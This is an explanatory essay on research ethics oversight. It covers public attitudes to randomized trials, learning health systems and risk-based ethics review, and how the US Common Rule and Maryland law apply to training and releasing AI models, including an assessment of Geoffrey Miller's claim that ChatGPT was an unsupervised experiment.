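Vogt, Heck and colleagues, in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (2024), surveyed 2,149 clinicians at Geisinger and 2,909 members of the public during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. They thought that daily news about vaccine trials might have made people more comfortable with experiments. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% of participants rated the test below both of the policies it compared, and only 6% to 35% rated it above both. Neither the public nor the clinicians showed a significant aversion to a test comparing two Covid vaccines, and 58% of the clinicians ranked that test as the best option. But both groups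 were averse to a test comparing two rules about masks. Vogt and colleagues suggest that everyone understood that a new vaccine needed testing, whereas many people assumed that experts already knew how masks should be used.

Clinicians were more averse than the public to a test of steroid drugs for Covid, which counts against the idea that medical training removes the aversion. But only 15% of the clinicians were doctors, about two-thirds were nurses, and all worked in one health system, so the result may not hold for doctors who run trials themselves.

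People may also choose differently from the way they judge. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about a program that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. The program could send letters that stressed what households would lose by not taking part, put reminders inside their refrigerators, or test one approach against the other. When participants had to name the most moral option, 39% picked the test, but when asked what they would choose themselves, 61% did. In a separate study, where the choice could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% of participants from the public and 67% of a small group of policy experts chose the test.

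These figures suggest that people often set aside moral discomfort when they see a use for the information. But the figures may overstate public support for testing. Participants in the study with real households could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a personal reason to want the data. A reminder inside a refrigerator is also a nearly harmless policy.

### Inconsistent attitudes and right answers

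The surveys are good evidence that many people judge a test more harshly than the policies it compares, at least in some situations, but they can't show whether those people are wrong. Someone who accepts two untested policies and rejects a test of them may well be inconsistent. As with the double standard in medicine, they could resolve this either by accepting the test or by objecting to the untested policies too. Meyer and colleagues themselves say that it is often reasonable to demand consent before anyone imposes an untested policy.

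Some people who objected to the experiment but not the policy may have been consistent. A reader may assume that a hospital director who gives everyone the same checklist has reasons, and that one who runs an experiment doesn't know what to do. This assumption is often false, but in cases where it was true, it would justify preferring the policy. The stories also didn't mention independent review or debriefing. Vogt and colleagues describe separate work in which telling people that patients would be asked for consent reduced the aversion but didn't eliminate it, so some of the original objections were probably about consent.

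Agreement wouldn't settle the question either. OkCupid would still have lied to its users even if everyone approved of its false match scores, and comparing badges with posters might still save lives even if everyone objected to it.

Public attitudes affect which tests take place. During the pandemic, researchers in Norway planned a randomized trial of reopening schools but had to abandon it for lack of support. By August 2021, researchers worldwide had registered more than 4,000 Covid trials, but only 41 tested measures such as masks and distancing rather than drugs or vaccines. Governments imposed many of those measures on whole populations anyway.

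## Learning health systems and oversight by risk

In 2007 the US Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, proposed that hospitals produce research evidence as a routine part of treating patients. An organization that does this is called a learning health system. Its doctors record treatments and results in a form that researchers can use, and it keeps changing its care in response to the findings. The Common Rule fits such a hospital badly, because almost any treatment there may both help the patient and add to general knowledge. The Belmont Report recommends review of any activity that has an element of research, so a committee that followed it might have to review much of the hospital's daily work.

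*Learning health care systems* (Wouters, van der Graaf and colleagues, 2020) explains that hospitals can adopt this idea to different degrees. In the most modest version, a hospital makes it easier for patients to join conventional studies and leaves consent and review as they are. A hospital can also organize its routine records for research, which changes nobody's treatment but puts patients' privacy at risk. In a more ambitious version, software compares each patient with earlier ones and suggests a treatment, and the result is added to the data for the next patient. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has tried this for lung cancer patients when its specialists had no single recommendation. A hospital that fully integrates research randomly assigns patients to different standard treatments as part of ordinary care.

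The distinction between research and practice still works for stored records, because doctors treat the patient and researchers analyze the data afterward. It is harder to apply to software that suggests treatments, because each treatment it suggests also tests a conclusion drawn from earlier patients.

### Five supposed differences between research and treatment

*Ethical Oversight of Learning Health Care Systems*, a Hastings Center special report from January 2013, contains two articles by the same six authors, one led by Nancy Kass and the other by Ruth Faden. Their co-authors included Peter Pronovost, who had led the Keystone project, and Tom Beauchamp, who had drafted the Belmont Report. The center's press release, *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research* (2013), described one of the six as the main architect of the system they wanted to replace.

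Kass and her colleagues examined five features that people use to tell research from treatment. Two come from the legal definition, and the other three are common beliefs about what research does to patients.

They argue that the aim of producing generalizable knowledge doesn't distinguish research from practice, because good care can have the same aim. Their main example is childhood cancer, where they say virtually all patients join clinical trials and doctors regard joining as standard care. Like Fiscella and colleagues, they add that knowledge can be more or less general.

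The example weakens the definition less than they suggest, because a children's cancer doctor can still say which parts of the treatment plan, such as random assignment, are there to answer a research question. The main problem is that the definition covers so much of a learning hospital's work that it no longer helps anyone decide what needs review.

The term "systematic investigation" doesn't separate research from practice, because hospitals now collect data systematically whether or not they do research. Accreditation and Medicare's reporting program both require this data collection. Emphasizing the word "investigation" doesn't help, because it may just be a synonym for research.

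Kass and her colleagues also dispute the common belief that research offers patients less benefit and more risk than treatment does. They cite reviews finding that patients in trials did no worse, on the whole, than patients outside them. They also cite an Institute of Medicine estimate that more than half of treatments in use lack adequate evidence, and note that infections acquired in health care kill about 100,000 Americans a year.

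Kass and her colleagues also dispute the common belief that only research adds burdens a patient doesn't medically need. Jerry Menikoff, who directed OHRP when the report appeared, had written that research often exposes people to risk for a purpose other than their benefit. Kass and her colleagues argue that ordinary care is full of needless tests and repeated visits, and that a doctor's good intentions don't make a needless test any safer. They concede that nobody knows whether research or care imposes more of these burdens.

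The remaining belief, that doctors follow a protocol in research but tailor treatment in practice, has exceptions on both sides. Insurers and hospitals restrict which drugs a doctor can prescribe, and the treatment patients get may depend on where they live. Some trials are also flexible. In a large trial of schizophrenia drugs, patients could switch to another drug without leaving the study, and in a trial of back surgery, 17% of the patients assigned to nonsurgical treatment chose surgery anyway.

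These comparisons are good evidence that research isn't always riskier than ordinary care. They are less useful for judging a particular study, because an average covers both first tests of new drugs and comparisons of existing ones. Insurers' restrictions also don't justify similar restrictions by investigators, since both may be bad for the patient.

Kass and her colleagues address Levine's argument about divided loyalty only in a note, where they write that an investigator's intentions matter mainly if they lead to worse care or extra burdens. Levine thought intentions mattered even in a perfectly safe study. Much of the later disagreement depends on which of them is right.

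The six authors conclude that the present rules overprotect some patients and underprotect others. Results tend to be worse in hospitals that rarely perform an operation, and they describe patients who have it there as experimental subjects from whom nobody learns. They have no figures for how many harmless studies go through full review, but say the number is probably significant.

### Seven obligations

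In the companion article, Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013), in *An ethics framework for a learning health care system*, drop the question of whether something is research. They apply the same rules to any "learning activity", meaning one that involves health care or people's health information and aims to find out how to improve care. There are seven obligations:

- respect patients' rights and dignity;
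- respect doctors' judgment;
- give each patient the best possible care;
- avoid burdens unrelated to health, such as lost privacy or extra visits;
- reduce unjust inequalities in health care;
- keep learning how to improve care; and
- as a patient, contribute to that learning.

Researchers, doctors, hospital managers, insurers and other purchasers of care share the first six obligations, and patients have the last. The obligations aren't ranked, so people have to settle conflicts between them case by case. Some obligations are also weaker in some cases. For most patients there is little evidence that one common blood pressure drug is better than another, so a study that restricts a doctor's choice between them overrides a judgment with little basis. Patients also rarely have strong views about how often a hospital should repeat a simple blood test, so studying that barely reduces their control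 over their lives.

The obligation on patients was new to research ethics, where most people had assumed that nobody has a duty to participate. Faden and colleagues give two reasons for it. First, everyone has an interest in good, affordable care, and hospitals can't learn how to provide it from the records of a few volunteers. Second, patients benefit from what doctors learned by treating earlier patients, so they owe something similar to later ones, and paying their bills doesn't fulfill that obligation.

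The duty would normally require patients to allow their data in a registry, let researchers review their records with names removed, and answer staff's questions about their care, provided that the project is likely to be useful and the data are secure. It would not require them to join a randomized trial of a new device, and investigators would still need their consent for that.

### Review that follows risk

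Under this approach, a reviewer starts by comparing what patients can expect with and without the learning activity. A computer prompt that reminds doctors to double-check a dose probably makes patients safer, even if researchers are studying it. A trial of a new kind of drug may leave patients worse off than approved treatment would.

Faden and her colleagues put off designing an oversight system, but they did not think research committees should review all medical practice. Some of them later proposed separate oversight panels. If a panel found that a project carried minimal risk and didn't conflict with patients' values, the hospital could run it without individual consent but would have to notify the public. Fiscella and colleagues suggested that such a panel read a one-page summary and either approve the project or refer it to an ordinary ethics committee.

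Public Health Ontario already uses a screening tool of this kind. As Ondrusek and colleagues describe it, staff complete 20 multiple-choice items on any project that systematically collects or uses data about people, whether or not it is research. The items cover sensitivity, recruitment and consent, data or sample collection, privacy, and commercial interests. Each answer has a score from 0 to 3, hidden from staff, and the highest single score determines how the project is reviewed.

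| Highest score | Risk | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None identified | None in advance; the ethics office keeps a record and audits periodically |
| 1 | Very low | One reviewer reads a short description |
| 2 | Minimal | At least two board members read a full application |
| 3 | More than minimal | The full board reviews the application |

Using the highest score prevents many harmless answers from offsetting one serious risk, but it also means that several small risks don't add up to a large one. The chair of the ethics board or a delegate then checks the result.

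Suppose a group of clinics compares two blood pressure drugs its doctors already prescribe. Doctors with no reason to prefer either drug assign one at random and can switch a patient at any time. Researchers follow the results in medical records. Most answers should score 0, since neither drug is new and nobody makes an extra visit. The random assignment and the identifiable records would probably raise the result to 2, so two board members would read a full application. If doctors prescribed as usual and researchers received only anonymous records, the result might be 0 or 1. A review at level 1 takes a few days, and the board takes two weeks or more.

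Suppose a hospital short of beds starts sending patients with severe pneumonia home two days early, with daily phone calls in place of nursing. Nobody has tested this, and managers plan to count deaths and readmissions for the hospital's own use. Under the Common Rule this is quality improvement, so no IRB reviews it. Under the Ontario system it should score 3 and go to the full board. But it might not, because most of the tool's categories concern recruitment and data, which suits a public health agency better than a hospital ward. The person who checks the score might have to notice that the danger comes from the early discharge itself.

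The hospital could also avoid screening by not counting the deaths. The tool covers only projects that produce evidence, so neither it nor the Common Rule applies to an unmeasured change in care. Screening by risk therefore corrects the unequal treatment of research and quality improvement, but still gives managers a reason not to measure what they do. To remove that reason, a hospital would have to screen any substantial change in care, much as Earl's panel would question doctors who want to use an untested treatment.

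### Defenses of the distinction

Some scholars who take the distinction seriously don't object to mixing research with care. Franklin Miller argued in 2003 that research and care are different activities with different duties. But in 2011 he, Emily Largent and Steven Joffe questioned the assumption that combining them must sacrifice present patients to future ones. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, they argued that integration could improve care for both. That supports integration only where present patients get care at least as good as they would otherwise, and someone has to check that they do. Morain, Joffe and Largent's *When Is It Ethical for Physician-Investigators to Seek Consent From Their Own Patients?* has since called for rethinking one of the old barriers between research and care, the advice that investigators should not ask their own patients to join a study.

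Goldstein, Weijer and colleagues (2018), in *Accommodating quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles*, would keep the distinction and make review lighter. They discuss a trial of the World Health Organization's surgical checklist in two Norwegian hospitals, where five surgical specialties adopted the checklist in random order. The ethics committee advised that using anonymous patient data was service improvement and needed no further approval. Goldstein and his colleagues object that the committee overlooked the surgeons, who were research participants too because the investigators were trying to change how they worked and had nurses record their compliance. Employees may find it hard to refuse a study their employer supports.

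Goldstein and his colleagues would send such a trial to a committee, with a quick review if the risk is low, and allow a waiver of consent if people can't reasonably avoid a minimal-risk change. In practice this differs little from what Faden and her colleagues want for low-risk research, and it avoids rewriting the regulations, which took over a decade last time. But it wouldn't require an ethics committee to review the early discharge of pneumonia patients, because that isn't research.

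Jansen (2025) defends the distinction on the basis of purpose, which Kass and her colleagues set aside. In *Social Philosophy and Policy*, she accepts that an activity can have several purposes, but says that its "orienting purpose" is the one that prevails when they conflict. When a child in a cancer trial reacts badly to a drug, the orienting purpose is the child's care if the doctor may change the dose freely, and research if the doctor must keep to the dose to protect the results.

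She proposes two models of consent. Under the research model, investigators must obtain written consent, work harder to ensure that people understand, and submit the consent form to outside review. The clinical model requires less on each point. She chooses between the models using her test of whether a devoted doctor would hesitate to recommend the study, and she rejects the Belmont Report's rule that any element of research calls for review.

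Jansen considers replacing the distinction with a rule that makes consent stricter as a study's balance of expected benefits and risks gets worse for its participants. She thinks this is partly right but leaves out other things patients care about, such as whether a study conflicts with their religion. She also warns against counting benefits to future patients, because a study could then look favorable while exploiting its participants. Even if the expected benefits and risks balance in a trial that adds an experimental drug to standard treatment, a good doctor might still want the patient to choose whether to take the drug instead of having it assigned at random.

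Her account explains better than a risk score why patients should know whose interests come first. But many of her verdicts depend on whether the study makes a patient's care worse, which Kass and her colleagues would also ask. She says little about untested treatment outside research, except that it has its own ethical problems and that she agrees with the Belmont Report's advice to study it early.

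### A duty to take part and the freedom to refuse

The Belmont Report treats consent as valid only if it is voluntary, and a patient who is told she has a duty to help may find it harder to say no. Goldstein and his colleagues see no compelling justification for such a duty. The argument from reciprocity is also weaker for people who have received little from the health system, such as those who could rarely afford a doctor, because they owe less to earlier patients.

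Faden and her colleagues can reply that the duty applies only to projects that pass their other tests, including the one on inequality, and that it is compatible with telling patients about a project and, where appropriate, asking for their consent. Having a moral duty also doesn't mean that others may enforce it, since people may have a duty to give to charity and still be free to refuse a particular collector. Faden and Kass have said, in remarks reported by Applied Clinical Trials, that their approach builds on the Belmont Report.

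But the 2013 article goes further than that reply allows, because it makes contributing to learning a condition of being a patient in a learning health system. Someone who is seriously ill may have no other hospital to go to. The condition is easiest to defend for records without names, since gaps in the data can mislead researchers and the patient has to do nothing. Even then, Wouters and colleagues point out that researchers may use the data for purposes that conflict with a patient's values. The condition is hardest to defend for interviews, because a hospital can learn a good deal from willing patients and so has little reason to press the others.

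### What hospitals have adopted

Few organizations had fully become learning health systems by 2020, according to Wouters and colleagues. The systems that used software to guide treatment were still small, covered particular diseases, and operated under study protocols instead of as routine care. The barriers included poor-quality records that hospitals couldn't exchange electronically, staff reluctance, and legal limits on changing consent.

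Three years later, *Gathering speed and countering tensions in the rapid learning health system* (Reid and Greene, 2023) cited a global commission's finding that the idea remained unfulfilled around the world. Ethical oversight was only one of eight problems the paper described. For example, managers want answers within a budget cycle, but a randomized trial can take years. Grants also often end before a hospital can make a successful change permanent.

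They found that projects meant both to improve local care and to inform other hospitals were still not clearly the responsibility of either research committees or the bodies that supervise clinical work. A research committee normally approves a fixed protocol, so a team that adjusts its project every few weeks must keep asking for amendments. Some hospitals have merged the two kinds of oversight, or include patients in low-risk studies unless they opt out. Others use a screening tool from Alberta, which rates ethical risks but also sorts projects into research and non-research. The Ontario tool doesn't sort projects this way, and it handled 55 of them in its first year. In the United States, the 2018 revision of the Common Rule kept the definition of research that Kass and her colleagues had criticized five years earlier.

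## Applying the US federal definition to AI training and release

The commissioners who settled the definition of research in the 1970s were thinking mainly of hospitals and universities. Five questions determine whether the Common Rule requires review when a company trains or releases an AI model:

1. Does a federal agency conduct or support the activity, or does the rule bind the organization in some other way?
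2. Is the activity a systematic investigation?
3. Did its organizers design it to produce generalizable knowledge?
4. Does it involve human subjects?
5. Does it fall into an exempt category?

An IRB has to approve the activity in advance only if the answer is yes to the first four questions and no to the fifth, though a few exemptions require limited IRB review. HHS's guidance on quality improvement puts the funding question last, but it is quicker to start there because that question excludes most of what AI companies do from this requirement.

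### Federal support

The Common Rule covers human-subjects research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's online copy of the regulation. OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects* defines support as the government "providing any funding or other support", so free time on a government supercomputer would probably count. The participating agencies include the Defense, Energy and Commerce departments and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

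But the support has to be for the research in question. An institution that takes part in federally supported research on people must first sign an assurance, a written promise to follow the rule. The promise applies only to research that a federal agency conducts or supports. If the Defense Department paid an AI company to study how soldiers use a chatbot, the rule would cover that study but not the company's privately funded tests on its other customers.

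A company can also fall under the rule through someone else's grant. According to HHS, an institution is generally "engaged" in human-subjects research if its employees collect data from people for research, obtain identifiable private information for research, or obtain subjects' consent. A company whose staff did any of these things for a university's federally funded study might therefore need its own assurance. A company that directly receives an HHS award for research on people is engaged even if contractors do all the work with the subjects.

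The phrase "otherwise regulates" only slightly extends the Common Rule's coverage. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) explained that the phrase covered activities an agency regulates specifically as research, not those it regulates only incidentally. The 2018 revision dropped this explanation, but an agency must still take administrative action to apply the rule to the research. A consumer protection agency's power to punish a company for deceiving chatbot users doesn't bring the company's studies of those users under the rule.

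Until 2026, an American institution could also volunteer to apply the rule to all its nonexempt research on people, whoever funded it, by ticking a box on its assurance form. OHRP could then enforce that commitment. A company that had never filed an assurance had made no such commitment.

### Whether model weights are generalizable knowledge

Training a frontier model easily counts as a systematic investigation, since developers plan it in detail and measure the results. It is much less clear whether they design the training to produce generalizable knowledge.

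The closest thing to an official answer comes from the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised the head of HHS. Its *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* is dated October 19, 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The committee accepted the argument that collecting data only to train or check an algorithm is not research, provided that developers will apply the algorithm only to data they already have. If they intend to use it on a broader community or on data not yet collected, the committee considered the work "directly akin to the development of a diagnostic tool". Developers of a blood test also need samples from some people before doctors can use the test on others. SACHRP concluded that AI tools should have the same degree of regulatory oversight as laboratory diagnostics. An earlier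 version, which HHS lists as approved in July 2022, didn't include this position.

A frontier model is meant for people outside its training data, so on SACHRP's reasoning its development should count as research. The comparison with a diabetes test also supports the best argument that the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, are generalizable knowledge. The test uses a blood sugar cutoff that researchers found by studying some patients and that doctors apply to everyone else. Weights also record patterns from a limited sample, and developers check that those patterns hold for text the model has never seen. Machine learning researchers call this generalization. The work could still count as research if the company kept the weights secret, because HHS doesn't require publication.

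The opposing argument is that weights are a product. The National Commission had theories and principles in mind, and nobody can read a model's weights as either. A shoe company that measures thousands of feet can make shoes that fit strangers, but the shoes aren't knowledge. If working for new people were enough to make something generalizable knowledge, almost any product designed with data about people would be the result of research. The diagnostic comparison also partly supports this side, because a study of how often a blood test detects a disease produces knowledge, while the test kit is the product the company sells.

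The argument that weights are a product is better, but it doesn't settle whether training is research, because developers usually also compare training methods to learn which will work for later models. A general finding about how to train models can qualify, since the Common Rule's definition of research isn't limited to knowledge about people. Suppose a team used identifiable conversations with users to find out whether one training method makes models more truthful than another. There would be a good case for calling the project human-subjects research, even though the finding is about models.

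### Whether a company's internal findings count

Companies also learn things from their users that they never publish. Some of these findings apply only to one product, for example that people complain less about a model's new version than about the old one. Others would apply much more widely, for example that people trust a chatbot more when it expresses uncertainty.

A company can reasonably say that a test for complaints is ordinary quality control. It wants to know whether to keep a change, like a hospital that counts infections after introducing a checklist. NIH's reading of "generalizable" supports this, since it requires the knowledge to apply beyond the institution. The best counterargument is about scale, since HHS was willing to call findings about Medicare beneficiaries alone generalizable, and the largest chatbots have several times as many users as Medicare has beneficiaries.

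The number of people a test affects is by itself a weak reason to call it research, because the federal definition depends on what the organizers set out to learn. A test run only to choose between two versions is probably not research, while one designed to learn how people respond to chatbots probably is. Many tests have both aims, and these need review under the Belmont Report's rule for mixed activities.

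Whether a project counts as research may also depend on who decides. UT Tyler's *Key Definitions* says that each IRB decides how to define "generalizable", so two universities could classify the same project differently. A company without an IRB classifies its own projects and has a reason to prefer a narrower definition.

### Human subjects, exemptions and waivers

People are human subjects if an investigator interacts with them or experiments on them, even if the investigator never learns their names. Otherwise, they are subjects only if the investigator uses private, identifiable information about them. According to the eCFR, information is private if, for example, people gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it won't become public. It is identifiable if the investigator can readily tell whose it is.

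In either case the information has to be "about" a living person. A chatbot company still can't easily argue that its users aren't subjects on the grounds that its model learns only from patterns across millions of them. SACHRP considered the example of researchers who collect photographs from websites to study human faces in general. It pointed out that researchers who establish the normal range for a laboratory test aren't interested in the individuals either, yet the same qualifier applies to them. The committee concluded that the regulation wasn't meant to require a separate decision on whether identifiable private information is about someone, and that requiring one would be an unjustified burden. In the July version, the committee had said more simply that people whose identifiable private information is used in AI research should count as human subjects.

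Most such research would still escape review through the exemption for secondary research, which reuses information collected for another purpose. The exemption applies if the information is publicly available, or if investigators record it so that they can't readily tell whose it is, don't contact the people, and don't try to identify them again. SACHRP thought these two conditions could cover much AI research but didn't protect people well enough, and it described much AI research as "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants. Someone who combines several datasets may be able to identify people whose names the researchers removed, and people who post on social media may not expect researchers to use what they write.

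SACHRP expected even the remaining, nonexempt studies to receive light oversight. It thought IRBs would probably class them as minimal risk, because collecting and using data is now part of everyday life, and that they would qualify for expedited review. It also thought they would very likely qualify for a waiver of consent, since researchers couldn't practicably do the work without one. It expected voluntary consent mainly where collecting the data is itself part of the research, as in developing a mobile health device.

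These predictions about how IRBs would behave are probably right, but the reasons behind them are weaker for chatbots. If data collection counts as minimal risk because it is widespread, companies that collect more data make it easier for researchers to do the same. And while it may be impracticable to ask millions of strangers for permission to use their old posts, a chatbot company can ask its users on screen.

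Under SACHRP's position on diagnostic tools, more AI development would therefore count as research, but its other answers suggest that little of that work would need full review or individual consent. SACHRP was advising the HHS secretary, and its advice didn't bind IRBs or companies. The advice addressed what counts as research on people under the Common Rule and didn't propose extending the rule to privately funded work.

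### Six activities tested against the rule

The table assumes that a federal agency supports each activity. Without that support or another legal tie, all six activities are excluded at the first question.

| Activity | Systematic investigation? | Generalizable knowledge? | Human subjects? | Exempt? | Where it drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on public text | Yes | Disputed | Mostly no | Yes, for private information already made public | Human subjects, or else exemption |
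| Work by paid raters and testers | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Often, if the task is harmless | Often at exemption; distressing work may need review |
| Training on users' conversations | Yes | Disputed | Yes, if identifiable | Disputed; depends on removing identities | Exemption, if identities are really gone |
| Randomized tests of model versions on users | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Rarely, if users haven't agreed | Generalizable knowledge, if the aim is only to choose a version |
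| General release | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Depends on what the company studies | The launch usually drops out as a service; a study built into it may not |
| Capability tests with no human participants | Yes | Often yes | No | Question not reached | Human subjects |

**Pretraining on public text.** In pretraining, developers train a model on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from public websites. They don't interact with the people who wrote it, and a public post usually isn't private information, so most of the writers are not human subjects. Some public pages do contain private information, such as a leaked medical record, but the exemption covers research that uses publicly available information. Posts in closed groups are harder to classify because their authors may reasonably have expected them to stay there. The 2018 revision also made people human subjects if an investigator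 "generates" identifiable private information about them. Training alone probably doesn't do this, but using the finished model to work out from scattered posts that a named person had a particular disease probably does.

**Work by paid raters and testers.** Developers pay people to compare a model's answers and to try to make it misbehave. They communicate with these workers and study what they send back. A rater's choice between two answers could be information about the answers, as when she checks facts, or about her own preferences, as when she judges which reply sounds kinder. If researchers analyze how ratings vary with the raters' age or politics, the raters are clearly human subjects.

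Many rating tasks would then be exempt as surveys if the records don't identify the raters or if disclosing their answers couldn't harm them. Another exemption covers benign behavioral interventions, which must be brief, harmless, and unlikely to offend or embarrass the adults who agree to them. Reading descriptions of child abuse for weeks to teach a model to refuse requests for them doesn't qualify.

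**Training on users' conversations.** People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and jobs, and they usually don't expect the company to publish what they say. Because the conversations are linked to accounts, they are identifiable private information. The secondary research exemption might apply if the company removed the account details before researchers saw the text. But users often type their own names or their employers' names, so removing the account details may not be enough.

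The secondary research exemption also applies only to information first collected for another purpose. A company that offers a chatbot as a service and later trains on the conversations can claim to meet this condition. If it set up the chatbot mainly to collect training data, the conversations are more like answers to a researcher's online questionnaire, and the exemption would not cover collecting them.

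**Randomized tests of model versions on users.** A company may give some users a friendlier version of a model to see whether they return more often. If it does this for research purposes, the different version is an intervention, so the users are human subjects even if the researchers see only anonymous totals. The exemption for benign interventions requires each person to agree in advance to the intervention and the data collection. Accepting general terms of service probably doesn't meet this condition, because the terms don't describe the test. An IRB could still waive consent if the risk was minimal and the study met the other conditions for a waiver.

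A similar test by the government might not need IRB review. Research by a federal agency on how to improve a public benefit or service program is exempt, so an agency could randomly assign people to one of two chatbots that explain how to claim a benefit. It would only have to list the project publicly before starting.

**General release.** *Science in the Era of ChatGPT, Large Language Models and Generative AI*, by Pournaras (2023), suggests that ChatGPT's release can be seen as research by OpenAI to get feedback that would improve its models. A notice that ChatGPT showed users at the time supports this: "Our goal is to get external feedback in order to improve our systems". But companies collect feedback on almost everything they sell, and a study of that feedback may be research without making the whole service research. By OHRP's reasoning about the Keystone checklist, if a company would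 have released the same model anyway, only its collection and analysis of data might need review. The release itself would more plausibly count as an intervention if the company designed or limited it to answer a research question.

Developers often test a model's capabilities on fixed sets of mathematics or programming problems. Such a test may produce generalizable knowledge about AI, but it has no human subjects, so it needs no IRB review even if a federal agency pays for it. That would change if the test recruited novices to see whether the model helped them with laboratory work, or used identifiable medical records.

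### Geoffrey Miller's claim about ChatGPT

In 2023 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, argued that OpenAI was running a behavioral experiment on more than 100 million people with no apparent human-subjects oversight. He said that OpenAI was collecting detailed personal data to produce generalizable knowledge, in the form of model parameters and insights about machine learning and how people use such systems. He wrote that an academic would need an IRB's approval to do this with even ten people. He added that if OpenAI had ever received federal research money, for example from NSF or the Defense Department's research agency DARPA, it had arguably violated the Common Rule.

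Miller's claim about the human subjects is well supported. OpenAI held conversations linked to user accounts, and SACHRP's reasoning implies that people are subjects if research uses their identifiable private information. Miller exaggerates slightly about academics, because a simple study of ten adults might be exempt.

His claim about generalizable knowledge is partly right. Model parameters are the weakest of his three examples, because weights look more like a product than like knowledge. Insights about machine learning and about how people use chatbots are much better examples. If OpenAI designed studies of its users to produce such insights, those studies could meet the definition of research, but that would not make every conversation with ChatGPT part of an experiment.

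The legal accusation fails as Miller stated it. The funders he named, NSF and the Defense Department, do follow the Common Rule, but a past grant for one project doesn't bring all of a company's later work under the rule. He would need to show that a federal agency supported the research on ChatGPT's users, or that OpenAI had an assurance in 2023 that voluntarily extended the rule to research without federal funding. He offered no evidence of either.

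An assurance without the ticked box would have given him a weaker argument. Under the terms in force in 2023, an institution with an assurance promised that a statement of ethical principles, such as the Belmont Report, would guide all its research on people, including privately funded research. That promise didn't require IRB review of the privately funded work.

Miller also worried that OpenAI might not be protecting users' medical information as HIPAA requires. But HIPAA mainly applies to health providers, insurers and companies that handle records for them, and someone who describes symptoms to an ordinary chatbot usually isn't dealing with any of these.

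Miller thought an honest consent form would warn users that their data could help build systems that might take their jobs, produce mass propaganda, or even threaten humanity's survival. The Common Rule wouldn't require most of these warnings, because its consent provisions concern foreseeable risks to the subject, not long-range effects on society. His strongest point is therefore the moral comparison between a small university study that needs review and a release to 100 million people that doesn't, since that comparison holds regardless of who funded the work.

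### Federal changes in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, the online regulation's definitions of "research" and "human subject" were unchanged. That April, the Congressional Research Service still listed as a question for policymakers whether the Common Rule should apply when researchers reuse identifiable private information to develop AI.

HHS reports that OHRP updated the assurance form in March 2026. OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form*, which explains the revision, says that institutions will no longer be able to use the form to extend the rule to research without federal support. This change to the voluntary box is the one that affects private companies most. Institutions may still extend the rule through their own policies, but OHRP won't oversee that research. The revision also drops the statement of ethical principles that covered all of an institution's research on people. As of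 February 2025, 12,533 institutions had active assurances.

Some universities had already stopped ticking the box. An article in NCURA Magazine (2024), a publication for research administrators, explained that they could keep the rule's standards as internal policy and have more flexibility in overseeing privately funded work. An AI company can also adopt the standards as internal policy, but OHRP will not check whether it follows them.

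OHRP has also lost much of its ability to give advice. Report on Research Compliance's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP—Tackles Oversight After 'Unchecking the Box'* (2026) reports that the office lost staff, including its director, after layoffs and a hiring freeze in spring 2025. HHS dissolved SACHRP at about the same time. Its successor's first project is about overseeing research at institutions that no longer commit to applying the federal rules to studies without federal funding.

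Other federal work on AI has dealt with different problems. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) summarizes a workshop OHRP held on the ethics of using AI in research with people. UMaine's *New NIH Guidance on Use of AI* (2026) describes advice that NIH issued in June to scientists who use AI when they apply for grants, manage awards or carry out research. That advice is about the integrity of NIH-supported research, and a company training a model on its customers' conversations would learn little from it about the Common Rule.

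A larger revision may be coming. In September, *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) reported that HHS had given notice of a rule that would loosen the Common Rule and add a new definition of undue influence on vulnerable subjects. According to Gill, the administration argues that the present rules no longer reflect "the realities of modern research". A later newsletter article, *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards* (butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid, 2026), predicts more exceptions to review by ethics boards. These writers strongly oppose the administration, and they were describing a plan, so the details may turn out differently. More exceptions could free some federally supported AI research from review, but they wouldn't affect a privately funded model release that the rule already doesn't cover.

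## Laws that reach privately funded tests on people

The Common Rule usually does not apply to a company that pays for its own studies, but other laws may require consent or outside approval before the company tests a product on people. Maryland applies the Common Rule to research on people no matter who funds it. The FDA oversees tests of medical products, including some software, and the European Union's AI Act sets conditions for testing certain AI systems on people before those systems go on sale.

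### Maryland's research statute

In 2001 Maryland's highest court decided *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute*, a case about a study of lead paint in homes where young children lived. The Maryland Attorney General notes in a summary of the state's research law that the court criticized IRBs and ruled on the legal duty that investigators owe their subjects. The next year the legislature passed House Bill 917, which took effect on October 1, 2002.

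FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002* prohibits research using a human subject unless it follows the federal regulations, and applies this rule to all such research even where those regulations limit their own reach. "Research" and "human subject" keep their federal meanings, according to FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2001*. Whether a study needs review in Maryland therefore doesn't depend on federal support, but the rest of the federal test still applies.

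In a letter to the governor, the Maryland Attorney General (2002) confirmed that the federal exemptions still apply. A company could therefore survey chatbot users in Baltimore without full review if the survey fell into an exempt category. But the Attorney General also concluded that anyone doing research needs a reasonable process for deciding what is exempt, and quoted federal advice that investigators should not decide this for their own studies. A product team that declared its own experiment exempt would be going against that advice.

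The law also adopts "any subsequent revision" of the federal regulations. If HHS loosens the Common Rule, as it reportedly plans to, Maryland's requirements will loosen automatically. But a Maryland university can't escape the rules by withdrawing a voluntary promise to the federal government, because state law imposes them anyway. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* puts this statute first in its list for researchers.

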